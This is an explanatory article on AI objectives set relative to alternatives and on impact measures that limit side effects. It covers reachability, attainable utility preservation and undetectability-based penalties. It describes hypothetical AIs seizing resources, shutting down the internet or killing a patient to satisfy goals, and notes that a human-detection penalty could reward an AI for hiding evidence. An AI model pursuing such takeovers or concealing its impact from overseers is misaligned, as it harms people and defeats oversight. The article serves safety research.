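# Setting AI objectives relative to explicit alternatives: how comparison limits side effects

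## What does it mean to set an AI's objective relative to an alternative?

An AI system that acts in the world needs an objective, a rule for scoring outcomes, to choose between courses of action. Usually the objective is a bare target, which scores each outcome on its own. For example, the score might rise with the number of paperclips. A relative objective scores an outcome by comparing it with a stated alternative, such as what would have happened if the AI had done nothing, or the result a trusted human operator would have got. AI safety researchers have studied relative objectives chiefly as a way to limit side effects, which are changes to the world that the task did not require and the designer did not want.

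Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. A state is a description of the world at one moment, such as where the robot and the box are and whether the vase is whole. An action is something the AI can do at that moment, and it leads, with certain probabilities, to a next state. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or odds over several actions, for every situation. The no-op is the action that stands for doing nothing. In a simulated room, the robot stays put; Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, suggest an empty string as another example. Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind, warned in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP that "doing nothing" has a clear meaning in toy environments but a much less clear one in the real world. An idle AI may also differ from an absent one, since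 people can react to its presence. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, therefore give the world without any AI its own transition probabilities, separate from those of every action the AI could take.

### Why an incomplete target causes side effects

Krakovna's stock example is a robot that has to cross a room with a vase in the middle. The straight path breaks the vase and a detour would not, so the breakage is a side effect. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) explain in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that a robot rewarded only for moving a box across the room would probably take the straight path anyway, because its score has no term for the vase and even a tiny gain on the box outweighs the loss. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot could also short an electrical socket or damage the walls, and nobody can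 list every possible kind of damage in advance. Amodei and colleagues expect the unlisted changes to be bad on average, because the current surroundings may already reflect what people prefer.

The gap between an AI's instructions and its designer's intent grows with the power of the system. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) uses three ordinary tasks as examples: make paperclips, filter the spam in this account, and cure this person's cancer. A weak AI would do them much as the designer intends, by improving production, sorting messages, or looking for compounds that attack cancer cells. A very powerful AI could instead seize the Earth's resources for paperclip factories and then start on the other planets. It could stop the spam by shutting down the internet, or eliminate the cancer by killing the patient and destroying all the cells in her body. All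 of these actions are compatible with the instructions as written, and a naive version of the paperclip goal requires the takeover of resources.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) formalised this worry as a theorem. Their model has L attributes that people value and limited resources, so past some point, more of one attribute means less of another. The AI's objective includes only J of these attributes, where J is smaller than L. If the optimisation settles at a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the AI could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an included one, and score higher, so the state would not be final.

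Their running example is a system that recommends content. The true value of a ranking is the sum of four attributes (advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and well-being of the community), whose squares can add up to at most 100. As an illustration, if revenue and engagement start at 2 each and diversity and well-being at 6 each, the true value is 16. If no attribute can fall below zero, an AI that maximises revenue plus engagement ends with about 7.1 for each of them and nothing for diversity or well-being. Its own score rises from 4 to 14.1, while the true value falls from 16 to 14.1. If diversity and well-being are held at 6, the AI can still raise revenue and engagement to about 3.7 each, and the true value rises to 19.5.

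Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that last step in general. If the unmentioned attributes stay where they were, and the target assigns the mentioned ones the same value people do, every gain on the target is a gain in true value. Without such a restriction, true value can fall below any given level. This happens when pushing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is impossible or undesirable, and when at least one unmentioned attribute can fall low enough. They concede that holding a large and unknown set of attributes constant is itself a hard problem.

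A fuller list of attributes may not solve the problem. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) builds on the same model and finds conditions under which catastrophic targets exist even though the target covers every attribute people care about. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that a sufficiently capable AI with a fixed objective about outcomes tends towards catastrophe because of its competence. In their example, a coding agent maintains an energy grid's software. If the agent does nothing, the grid runs as its human staff run it now. If it acts at random, it may cause a few minor problems, but even getting a code change accepted takes skill. Serious harm requires an agent good enough to find extreme strategies that score well. Their proof assumes that, once the designer's true preferences are given, the target carries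 no further information about the environment. A penalty that depends on what this particular environment would have done without the AI may not meet that assumption, so the theorem does not settle whether relative objectives also tend towards catastrophe.

### Three instructions for one task

In the spam task, let X be the user's current filter. The designer could set a bare target of letting as little spam as possible into the inbox. The designer could also ask the AI to do better than X by letting in less spam, or to filter the spam and leave everything else as it would be under X.

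Shutting down the internet fully satisfies the bare target. It also does better than X, because a network that is shut down delivers less spam than any filter lets through. "Do better than X" includes an alternative, but compares the plan with it only on the quantity that the bare target already scored. "Leave the rest as it would be under X" extends the comparison to everything else. The internet would still be running under the old filter, so shutting it down makes a very large difference, which counts against the plan.

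"Do better than X" is a natural way to judge results. In their work on catastrophic performance, Marklund and colleagues set X as the value people would get if nobody deployed the AI, and call any performance below that detrimental. By this measure, a robot that accidentally knocks over a vase may perform detrimentally, but hardly catastrophically. However, the measure is a single total, so a large gain in one place can offset a loss in another. Amodei and colleagues also suggest starting from a policy that is known to be safe but mediocre and improving on it, which is close to "do better than X" with X chosen for its safety. Objectives tied to a reference policy, a known way of behaving that the AI stays close to, build on this idea.

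Naiff and Goel discuss Eliezer Yudkowsky's puzzle of how to make an AI put two strawberries, identical down to the cellular level, on a plate "and do nothing else". Making the strawberries requires a very powerful AI, and work on low impact tries to make the instruction to do nothing else precise. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) divides a reward function in the same way. One part covers the task, which the designer can specify fairly well, having built the AI for it. The other part covers how the AI should behave in its environment whatever the task. It is easy to make mistakes in this part because the designer has to anticipate everything else that could happen. The paper connects this difficulty with the frame problem, known in AI research since 1969, which is that a description of an action must include both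 what the action changes and what it leaves unchanged. Penalising large changes is a rough substitute for the part of the reward function that the designer cannot write out.

### The general form

Armstrong and Levinstein wrote the instruction as a formula:

U = u − μR

The AI maximises U. The task score u measures success at the job, such as spam caught or boxes moved. The impact measure R scores how far the AI's conduct moves the world from the alternative, and is zero when the AI makes no difference that the measure detects. The penalty weight μ sets how much this deviation counts against the task score. The AI maximises u alone when μ is zero, and scores best by doing nothing when μ is very large.

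In the robot and vase example, suppose u ranges from 0 to 1, with a small deduction for a slow crossing, and R is the number of broken vases. These values are illustrative.

| Plan | u | R | U when μ = 0 | U when μ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight through the vase | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Around the vase | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Stand still | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without the penalty the robot breaks the vase for the sake of 0.05. Any μ above 0.05 sends it round.

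Armstrong and Levinstein also require that u have an upper limit, preferably one the AI can nearly reach without much difficulty, and that R have none. As the table shows, if u can't exceed 1 and μ is 0.5, every plan with R above 2 scores worse than standing still. If u instead counts paperclips without limit, a plan that makes a trillion of them can outscore standing still despite almost any penalty, so the AI will accept a large impact in order to make more paperclips.

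Armstrong and Levinstein's manuscript is dated 2015, but they posted it publicly only in 2017. In June 2016, Amodei and colleagues of Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley listed negative side effects first among five research problems in AI safety, ahead of reward hacking (scoring well through a loophole), oversight that requires too many resources to give often, safe exploration, and situations unlike those in training. They discussed penalties for "change to the environment" as one answer and credited an earlier, informal discussion of "low impact agents". In the AXRP interview, Krakovna said that, in her view, the comparison with a world of inaction first appeared in Armstrong and Levinstein's paper.

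Later writers use the same form with different symbols. Naiff and Goel write V − μP. Lindner and colleagues write the penalty as λ · d(s, b), where λ is the weight, s is the actual state, b is the state under the alternative, and d is the deviation measure, which gives the distance between the two states. Splitting R into b and d makes it easier to see which of them causes the problem when a penalty doesn't work as intended.

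Researchers have applied the same form of objective to agents built on language models, which carry out instructions by calling tools such as email or databases. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), research on unwanted changes made by these agents has mostly focused on evaluation, for example by having a language model imitate the real tools so that risky actions can be detected without doing damage. *LCO* (2026) includes side effects in the agent's own decisions. It addresses a failure in which an agent becomes more helpful but less safe as it repeatedly acts and sees the results. At each step, it weighs an action's contribution to the task against a penalty e for the action's potential side effects. The penalty takes the action and the current state as inputs, but not an alternative, so any comparison with another course of events has to be part of how e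 is calculated.

### What the designer has to supply

The R column in the vase table was easy to fill in. Outside a toy example, filling it in requires a more complex method, which Naiff and Goel divide into a default world, a measure of impact and a prediction model.

The default world is the alternative relative to which the AI's objective is set. Armstrong and Levinstein use the world in which the AI was never turned on. Other proposals use the world as it was at the start, or the world that would follow if the AI stopped acting now. The AI can behave very differently depending on which default is used.

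The measure of impact has to pick out the differences that matter, because any action rearranges countless atoms and the effects spread. Armstrong and Levinstein remark that it matters little if the US president's atoms are slightly to the left of where they would otherwise have been, but a great deal if the AI escapes and eliminates humanity. The measure has to turn that judgement into a number, whether by tracking chosen features of the world or by assessing what remains possible in it.

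The AI uses a prediction model, or world model, to predict the effects of its actions. Before the robot moves, it has to forecast how the room will look if it follows a given plan and how it would look under the alternative. The robot compares the two forecasts using the deviation measure, subtracts the weighted result from the task score, and repeats the process for the next plan. After acting, it can check the first forecast against the actual room, but it can never observe the room under the alternative. R is therefore the AI's own estimate, and if the model wrongly predicts that the vase would have fallen anyway, R will show no impact when the robot breaks it. Naiff and Goel consider this part of the problem as important as the choice of default and measure, but in 2023 they found so little written about it that their own discussion took barely a page.

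## When does naming an alternative change what the AI does?

The instruction to do better than the user's current spam filter left the AI free to shut down the internet. The same problem arises with any task if the AI's score is simply its own result minus that of a fixed alternative.

Suppose an AI runs a paperclip workshop and has three plans. It can stand idle and make nothing, run the machines as usual and make 10 boxes, or take over the neighbouring workshops and make 100. If its objective is to make as many boxes as possible, it chooses the takeover. The designer then asks it to beat a human operator, who would have made 7 boxes, and scores each plan by its output minus 7. The plans now score −7, 3 and 93, so the takeover still beats the next-best plan by 90 boxes.

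### Why a fixed alternative cancels out

Let V(a) be the expected score of action a under the bare target, and c the expected score of the alternative. For any two actions a and a′,

[V(a) − c] − [V(a′) − c] = V(a) − V(a′)

The c cancels, so the order of the actions and the gaps between them stay the same. The action with the largest difference from the alternative is the action with the largest V.

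This also holds when the alternative is uncertain. If the operator might make anywhere from 0 to 50 boxes, the AI subtracts the average, which is the same number for all three plans. The value of c can also vary between situations, for example by falling on days with a power cut, as long as it doesn't depend on what the AI does. The AI doesn't need an accurate estimate of c either. If it believes the operator would make 700 boxes instead of 7, every plan scores badly, but the takeover still scores best. A plain difference therefore gives no protection against side effects.

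Tasks that can end early are an exception. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) points out that adding a constant to the reward at every step often changes the best policy if the AI's behaviour affects how many steps there are. The constant makes no difference in tasks that have a fixed length or never end. Suppose one plan earns 1 point a step for ten steps and another earns 2 points a step for three steps. The first wins by 10 to 6. If the designer subtracts an alternative worth 0.8 points at every step, the totals become 2 and 3.6. The shorter plan now wins because the designer subtracts the alternative from it only three times, instead of ten.

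### Subtraction as an aid to learning

Machine-learning researchers often subtract an alternative precisely because doing so makes learning easier without moving the optimum. One use is in teams of learning agents that share a single score, where each agent struggles to tell its own contribution from everyone else's. *Resource Abstraction for Reinforcement Learning in Multiagent Congestion Problems* (2019) describes a common remedy, the difference reward:

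Dᵢ = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ)

Agent i's difference reward is Dᵢ = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ), where G(z) is the score of the whole system and G(z₋ᵢ) is the score of a hypothetical system without agent i's contribution. Suppose a team of warehouse robots moves 100 boxes on Monday and would have moved 97 without robot i. On Tuesday, several other robots break down, and the team moves 63 boxes instead of the 60 it would have moved without robot i. The team's score drops by 37, but robot i's difference reward is 3 on both days. Any action that increases Dᵢ also increases G, so the robot still learns to do what is best for the team. G(z₋ᵢ) is difficult to calculate because nobody sees the team work without robot i.

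*Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, an early work on the subject, gives the general rule. If an agent's private score is the team's score minus any quantity that depends only on the other agents' moves, the private score ranks the agent's actions exactly as the team's score does. One such score, the "aristocrat utility", subtracts what the team would get on average if the agent chose its action again at random with its usual probabilities.

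*COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to teams that act in a fixed order, such as language models that pass work down a line. Because later agents react to what an earlier agent did, the subtracted term for each agent depends only on the moves made before its turn. The term averages over what the agent might have done next and how the later agents would have responded. With the team's objective unchanged, this method lowered regret (the reward lost compared with the best possible) during training by 17% on science questions relative to the best comparable method. On Python coding, it lowered regret by 61% relative to a method that gives every agent the same team reward.

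Single learners use the same device. In a policy-gradient method, the learner tries an action and then adjusts its policy in proportion to

(r − b) ∇log π(a)

Here r is the reward, π(a) is the probability of the action, and ∇log π(a) is the direction in which to change the policy to make the action more likely. The subtracted number b is called a baseline. On average, b contributes b · Σ π(a)∇log π(a), which equals b · ∇Σ π(a). The probabilities always add up to 1, so this term is zero. The baseline can make individual updates less noisy, but it does not affect their average direction.

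GRPO, a popular method for training language models to reason, samples several answers to the same question and subtracts their average reward from each answer's reward. *Le Critique* (2026) notes that this average includes the reward of the answer being evaluated, so it is not quite independent of that answer. However, this only multiplies every update by a constant. If one of four answers is correct, GRPO gives it 0.75 and the others −0.25. Comparing each answer only with the other three would give 1 and −⅓, so the GRPO values are three quarters as large.

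The original version of GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. According to *ViRA* (2026), this biases the updates, because the divisor depends on every answer in the group. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, worked out what training maximises when answers are either right or wrong. Let p be the model's probability of answering a question correctly. Training maximises the average of p over all questions without the division, and roughly the average of arcsin √p with it. A small gain in p therefore counts about five times as much on a question the model gets right 1% of the time as on one it gets right half the time. With only one question, the division doesn't change the best policy, because arcsin √p rises whenever p does. With many questions, Davis and Recht find the practical effect hard to predict,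 although a model flexible enough to answer all of them perfectly would have the same optimum either way.

A baseline can affect whether the learner finds the best action even when it doesn't change which action is best. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, trained a learner to choose between three actions with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. They shifted the baseline half a point up or down from the value that minimises noise, which adds the same amount of noise either way. All fifteen runs settled on the best action with the higher baseline, but some settled on the action worth 0.7 with the lower one.

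In one task, a learner chooses between two actions, worth 1 and 0, with a baseline of −1. Subtracting −1 turns a reward of 0 into 1, so trying the action worth 0 makes the learner more likely to try it again. Between 5% and 22% of runs got stuck on that action, depending on the size of the updates. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) cites evidence that preventing a learner from committing too early may matter more than reducing noise. Subtracting a constant can also help a learner explore. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022) gives a toy example in which lowering every reward by the same amount left the best policy unchanged but helped the learner find it much faster.

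### Training on pairs of answers

Companies often train chatbots on comparisons: a person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. This may look like a relative objective, but the comparison is usually only a way of learning a score. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, developers use the pairs to train a reward model, which gives each answer a single number. The standard assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that the probability of preferring answer y to answer y′ is

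σ(r(y) − r(y′))

where r is the score and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Once the reward model exists, it can score an answer without a second answer to compare it with. The chatbot then learns to produce answers with high scores, usually with an added penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as. Without that penalty, this is a bare target.

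*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves that adding the same constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt doesn't change the predicted preferences. The pairs can therefore show that one answer to a medical question is better than another, but not that either is good. This doesn't matter for choosing between answers to that question, since the unknown constant cancels like c above.

A developer can instead make the objective the probability that people prefer the chatbot's answer to one from a fixed rival. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) argues that this win rate is the only evaluation grounded in preference data alone. Maximising it can lead to a different choice from maximising the average score, as a worked example in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) shows. Three answers have scores of 0, log 9 (about 2.2) and log 2 (about 0.7). Without restrictions, always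 giving the second answer is best by either measure. Suppose a constraint rules that out, and the best remaining options are to give the first answer two thirds of the time and the second one third of the time, or always to give the third. The mixture has the higher average score, 0.73 against 0.69, but the third answer beats it in about 50.5% of comparisons.

Any objective that always rises with the lead over a fixed alternative ranks guaranteed outcomes in the same order as the bare target. But the AI may choose differently between gambles if the curve relating the lead to the objective bends. The S-shaped curve bends because it flattens out, so a very large lead adds little to the probability of winning.

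### What does change the choice

Suppose the designer asks the paperclip AI to match the human operator instead of beating them. The AI now minimises the distance between its output and the operator's 7 boxes. The three plans miss by 7, 3 and 93 boxes, so it runs the machines as usual. The operator's output is still fixed, but it no longer cancels out when the AI compares plans, because overshooting counts against a plan as much as falling short. The AI's estimate of that output can therefore change its choice. If it wrongly believes the operator would make 700 boxes, it chooses the takeover, which comes closest to 700. Under the plain difference, the same mistake had no effect on the choice.

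Matching the operator's output limits how many boxes the AI makes, which is not quite what the designer wants. An impact measure applies the same idea to the rest of the world, so that both flooding a field and draining a lake count as deviation. Suppose the alternative is doing nothing, and the three plans deviate from it by 0, 2 and 80. The table gives their scores under several objectives, including U = u − μR with two values of the penalty weight μ.

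| Plan | Output u | Deviation R | Lead over the operator, u − 7 | u − 2R | u − 0.5R | u capped at 10, minus 0.5R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand idle | 0 | 0 | −7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Run as usual | 10 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| Take over | 100 | 80 | 93 | −60 | 60 | −30 |

With μ = 2, the AI runs the machines as usual. With μ = 0.5, the penalty is too weak, and the AI goes back to the takeover. The AI chooses usual operation only when μ is between about 1.15 and 5, and above that range it stands idle. A designer who doesn't know these numbers in advance could easily pick a μ outside the range.

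The last column adds the upper limit on u that Armstrong and Levinstein require. If boxes beyond the tenth earn nothing, the takeover scores 10 − 80μ and usual operation scores 10 − 2μ. Usual operation is then better for every positive μ, so preventing the takeover no longer requires a minimum weight. The AI still stands idle if μ is above 5. The designer could also set the limit relative to the alternative, for example by giving no credit for more than 3 boxes above the operator's 7. The alternative's value then affects the choice because it determines where the credit stops.

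Without a penalty, a cap only makes the two plans tie, and a little uncertainty can make the takeover score higher. Suppose usual operation has a 99% chance of reaching 10 boxes, and the takeover has a 99.9% chance because it provides spare machines. If a failed plan makes nothing, the expected capped outputs are 9.9 and 9.99 boxes, so an AI with no penalty takes over the neighbouring workshops for an expected gain of 0.09 boxes. A penalty with μ above roughly 0.0012 prevents this.

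Naming an alternative can also change the AI's choice when the AI judges actions by their worst case across several world models. The alternative's score may differ between models, and this can change which model gives the worst result. The choice can also change when the AI can influence the alternative, because it can then raise its own score by making the alternative worse.

### Whether a bare target already contains a comparison

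A bare target names no alternative, but it might contain an unstated one, judging by a debate in philosophy about what it means to promote a goal. On a common view, an action promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely, but philosophers disagree about what it must be more likely than. Nathaniel Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* examines three answers and gives a counterexample to each.

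- **More likely than if the agent did nothing** (a baseline suggested by Mark Schroeder). Artie will get a job at Princeton by doing nothing, and any action at all will ruin the application. Doing nothing secures the job, but it cannot make the job more likely than doing nothing does.
- **More likely than if the agent did not take this action** (Stephen Finlay). A letter to the department chair or the dean will get Artie the job, and a letter to the college president will not. If Artie didn't write to the chair, Artie would write to the dean. Writing to the chair therefore doesn't raise the chance of getting the job, even though it guarantees it.
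- **More likely than just before the action.** Artie's chance of tenure is 95% with regular publication, 75% with sporadic publication and 0.1% with none. Artie is conscientious and will probably publish regularly, so the chance beforehand is about 91%. Sporadic publication then counts as working against tenure, although it is far better than publishing nothing.

Sharadin's solution, developed in earlier work with Dellsén, is to always name both options being compared. For example, publishing sporadically *rather than* not at all promotes tenure, but publishing sporadically rather than regularly does not.

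These counterexamples are a problem for a definition of "promote", but they mostly don't change what an agent should choose. When the baseline is doing nothing, Artie's inaction scores 0 and every action scores −1, so inaction is still best. When the baseline is the chance beforehand, regular publication scores about +0.04, sporadic publication −0.16 and no publication −0.91, which is the right order. In both cases, the same baseline is subtracted from every option, so it doesn't affect their ranking.

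Finlay's baseline is different because it changes with the action. Suppose three plans are worth 10, 9 and 0, and the agent would ordinarily choose them with probabilities of 10%, 80% and 10%. Without the best plan, the agent would get 8 on average, so that plan scores 10 − 8 = 2. The second-best plan scores 9 − 5 = 4, because the agent would average only 5 without it. An AI that maximised this difference would choose the second-best plan. An AI with a bare target has no such baseline. It compares only the available plans, and subtracting the value of any fixed alternative from each wouldn't change its choice.

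Sharadin uses the contrastive view to challenge Nick Bostrom's argument that a superintelligent AI with almost any goal would have a reason to acquire extreme amounts of resources. Sharadin accepts that acquiring extreme resources rather than none promotes almost any goal. But this reason is dangerous only if the AI can't acquire a moderate amount instead, and he suggests that even a guaranteed basic income for AI systems could give it that option. A reason to acquire extreme rather than moderate resources would be much more worrying, but Sharadin argues that many goals don't provide one. For example, a person with one dollar is as likely to succeed in buying a stick of gum as a person with a million.

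The paperclip plans fit this analysis. If the goal is to make 10 boxes and running as usual is certain to achieve it, the takeover promotes the goal compared with standing idle, but not compared with running as usual. If the goal is to make as many boxes as possible, the takeover promotes it compared with either alternative. Sharadin is right that the answer depends on the content of the goal, but his gum example works only if the two chances are exactly equal. In the uncertain version of the paperclip case, the takeover raises the chance of making 10 boxes from 99% to 99.9%, so an AI that maximises that chance would choose the takeover over running as usual.

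Sharadin's reply about open-ended goals, such as calculating the digits of pi, also applies here. Pursuing extreme resources is harder than pursuing moderate ones, and failure could be more devastating, so the attempt may lower the overall chance of success. This is plausible for many agents, but it makes the AI's restraint depend on the risk that a takeover fails, and that risk may shrink as the AI becomes more capable.

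## How is the difference from the alternative measured?

The assumed deviations of the three paperclip plans, 0, 2 and 80, determined which plan the AI chose. In practice, a designer needs a deviation measure, a rule that calculates these numbers from the actual state s and the state b under the alternative.

The most literal rule would add up how far every particle has moved. *Worrying about the Vase*, an essay on side effects, explains that this fails because random effects throughout the universe would swamp anything that happens on Earth. Saving a vase from a fall would also count as much as breaking one, because the distance between a world with the vase and a world without it is the same in both directions.

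### Twenty billion questions

Armstrong and Levinstein replace the particles with millions or billions of coarse variables. Their examples are the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Two worlds count as the same if every variable has the same value after rounding. The impact measure is then

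R = max |P(V | on) − P(V | off)|

where V is one complete list of values, "on" means that the AI started up, and "off" means that the signal to start it never arrived. The AI estimates how likely each list is in either case, and R is the largest gap it finds. If a list has a probability of 40% without the AI and 43% with it, and no other gap is larger, R is 0.03. If the AI makes a list almost certain that would otherwise have been almost impossible, R is close to 1.

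The measure can use variables nobody cares about, such as the brightness of the South Pole. Armstrong and Levinstein's idea is that an AI can't gain great power without disturbing some of the variables, and each new variable is one more condition that a dangerous plan has to meet. Having many variables matters more than defining each one exactly. A stock exchange's "closing numbers" could be whatever signal arrives on a particular wire, even if the exchange no longer exists. A few variables are unsuitable because they depend too directly on whether the AI is running, such as its own electricity use. An AI that had already taken control could set every variable to its expected value, so the measure has to stop it before that point.

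Comparing probabilities also keeps R small when a trivial action has a large but unpredictable effect. In Armstrong and Levinstein's example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. Because the voter has apricots instead of biscuits, he votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. The AI could not have predicted this, so its forecasts with and without the breakfast are nearly the same.

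Taking the maximum can miss large changes when the lists are very detailed. Suppose the world without the AI could match any of 1,000 lists with equal probability, and the world with the AI could match any of 1,000 completely different ones, also with equal probability. The largest gap for any single list is only 0.001, while half the sum of all the gaps is 1, the highest possible value. The maximum works better against an AI that steers the world towards one narrow outcome, and Armstrong and Levinstein accept that "softer" versions could replace it. Naiff and Goel compare the variables' values instead of the probabilities of whole lists, and take the expected size of the largest difference in any one variable. This version depends on the units, since the same change in air pressure is a much bigger number in pascals than in bars.

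Armstrong and Levinstein also considered comparing the two probability distributions without choosing any variables. The usual measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is infinite here because the AI is certain to be on in one distribution and certain to be off in the other. Other divergences are finite, but they compare so little of the worlds' content that an AI might match the distribution's overall shape while still reorganising the world around its task.

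Another of their proposals replaces the physical variables with a large set of goals:

R = max |E(u′ | F, on) − E(u′ | F, off)|

Here u′ is any goal in the set, E is its expected score, and F is any collection of other facts about the world. R is small if learning that the AI was on would barely change the expected score for any goal, whatever else one knew. Ideally, the set would include roughly everything people might care about.

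### Undetectability

If no evidence available today could show whether someone lived in nineteenth-century London, that person probably had very little impact. Armstrong and Levinstein apply the same reasoning to an AI. They imagine an ideal observer who examines the world, perhaps fifty years later, and tries to work out whether the AI was ever turned on. By their measure, the AI has no impact if all the evidence is equally likely whether or not it was turned on.

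An ideal observer with all the data might always find some trace of the AI, so Armstrong and Levinstein measure how much data the observer needs. Let ρ be the smallest random fraction of the data that is more than ten times as likely if the AI is on as if it is off, or the reverse. An AI that covers the planet with factories leaves evidence everywhere, so ρ is tiny. Their formula sets the penalty R equal to ρ, which would penalise the AI more for being harder to detect. A working penalty has to fall as ρ rises, as 1 − ρ does, for example. With that penalty, an AI detectable from 0.1% of the data scores 0.999, and one that takes 60% to detect scores 0.4.

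The observer has to be ideal, because a penalty based on what human investigators would find could reward the AI for hiding the evidence. But the AI can only guess what such an observer would conclude, since it can't predict as well as the observer can.

### Reachability

A long list of variables doesn't directly show whether anyone can reverse a change. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, therefore use measures based on what the AI can still bring about. They define the reachability of state y from state x as

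reach(x; y) = max E[γᴺ]

where N is the number of steps from x to y, γ is a discount factor of at most 1, and the maximum is over all the policies the AI could follow. With γ = 0.99, a state three steps away has a reachability of about 0.97, and a state that the AI can never reach has a reachability of 0. With γ = 1, reachability is simply the probability of ever getting there.

Unreachability is the difficulty of getting from the actual state to the alternative:

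d(s; b) = 1 − reach(s; b)

The deviation is 0 if the AI is already in state b and 1 if it can never reach b. But breaking one vase and breaking a hundred both make the intact room unreachable, so both have a deviation of 1. If the task itself requires something irreversible, such as breaking eggs for an omelette, the AI incurs the maximum penalty at once and has no further reason to be careful with the kitchen.

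Relative reachability compares the AI's access to every state, instead of only its access to b:

d(s; b) = (1/|S|) Σ max(reach(b; x) − reach(s; x), 0)

The sum is over all states x, and |S| is the number of states. Suppose the AI could reach all ten states under the alternative but only seven after an action. With γ = 1, each lost state adds 1 to the sum, so the deviation is 3/10. An action that leaves only one state reachable has a deviation of 9/10. If neither action leaves b reachable, unreachability is 1 for both, so it doesn't distinguish them. This mattered in a gridworld, a simple simulation on a grid of squares, where only relative reachability kept the AI from pushing a box into a corner permanently.

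Relative reachability calculates the loss of access to each state separately, so a new option can't make up for a lost one. Krakovna and colleagues contrast this with empowerment, which measures an agent's overall control over its future. If the AI destroys a vase but gains access to a plate of sushi, its empowerment may stay the same, while relative reachability still counts the loss of the vase.

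However, the number of lost states is only a rough guide to the amount of damage. Suppose a room contains only vases that nobody can mend. Each vase is either whole or broken, so breaking one rules out half of the states that were still reachable. The first broken vase adds 0.5 to the deviation, the second adds 0.25, and the tenth adds less than 0.001, so breaking a hundred vases produces barely more deviation than breaking ten. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting states differently, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback. They also concede that comparing every pair of states is feasible only in gridworlds, and propose using a sample of representative states elsewhere.

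Some harms don't reduce the AI's options, as an article from the Future of Life Institute (2018) acknowledges. For example, a household robot that reads someone's private letters and puts them back may still be able to reach every state it could before.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure the AI's ability to achieve goals instead of its ability to reach states. The designer gives the AI a set of auxiliary goals, which it never actually pursues. For each goal i, Qᵢ(a) is the highest score the AI could expect if it took action a now and then pursued that goal as well as it could. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), compares each action with the no-op:

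R(a) = Σ |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(no-op)| / Σ Qᵢ(no-op)

Suppose three auxiliary goals are worth 4, 5 and 1 after the no-op, and 6, 5 and 0 after the action. The absolute changes are 2, 0 and 1, which add up to 3. Dividing this by the sum of the no-op values, 10, gives a deviation of 3/10. If only losses count, the gain of 2 is left out and the deviation is 1/10.

Dividing by the no-op total means the scale of the auxiliary goals doesn't matter, so multiplying all their scores by 100 leaves the ratio at 3/10. Adding a constant does change the ratio. If every value rises by 10, the changes still add up to 3, but the total becomes 40 and the deviation falls to 0.075. To avoid this, Turner and colleagues suggest dividing by the penalty for some mild action instead, because a constant cancels out of both penalties. The version of AUP in Krakovna and colleagues' paper divides by the number of goals, which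 would give deviations of 1 and ⅓ in this example.

Dividing by the no-op total also gives the penalty weight μ a clear meaning. An action that reduces the attainable value of every auxiliary goal to zero has a deviation of exactly 1, so μ is the penalty for losing all of that value. In Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, reaching the goal square earned 1 point and ended the episode, after which the AI could achieve nothing else. Finishing was therefore worth 1 − μ, and the AI never finished when μ was above 1.

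Krakovna and colleagues show that AUP and relative reachability are versions of one formula:

d(s; b) = Σ wₓ f(Vₓ(b) − Vₓ(s))

Vₓ(s) is the value of state s for some purpose x, wₓ is a weight, and f determines which differences count. In relative reachability, each purpose is to reach a particular state, and f ignores gains. In AUP, each purpose is an auxiliary goal, and f treats gains and losses alike. The designer can choose the purposes and f separately, for example by counting gains in reachability as well.

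### Future tasks

Two years later Krakovna worked from a different starting point. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, argue that side effects matter because people may want the AI to do something else in the same environment afterwards. A robot that breaks the vase on its way across the room can't put flowers in it tomorrow. The AI therefore gets a bonus for being well placed to carry out an unknown future task:

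bonus = β · D · Σ F(i) · γⁿ

F(i) is the probability that task i comes next, n is the number of steps the AI would need to complete it, and β is the importance of future tasks. D is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that. In the paper, every future task is to reach a particular state, and all states are equally likely to be the goal. If the only possible future task were to return to the starting state, the bonus would reward only reversibility.

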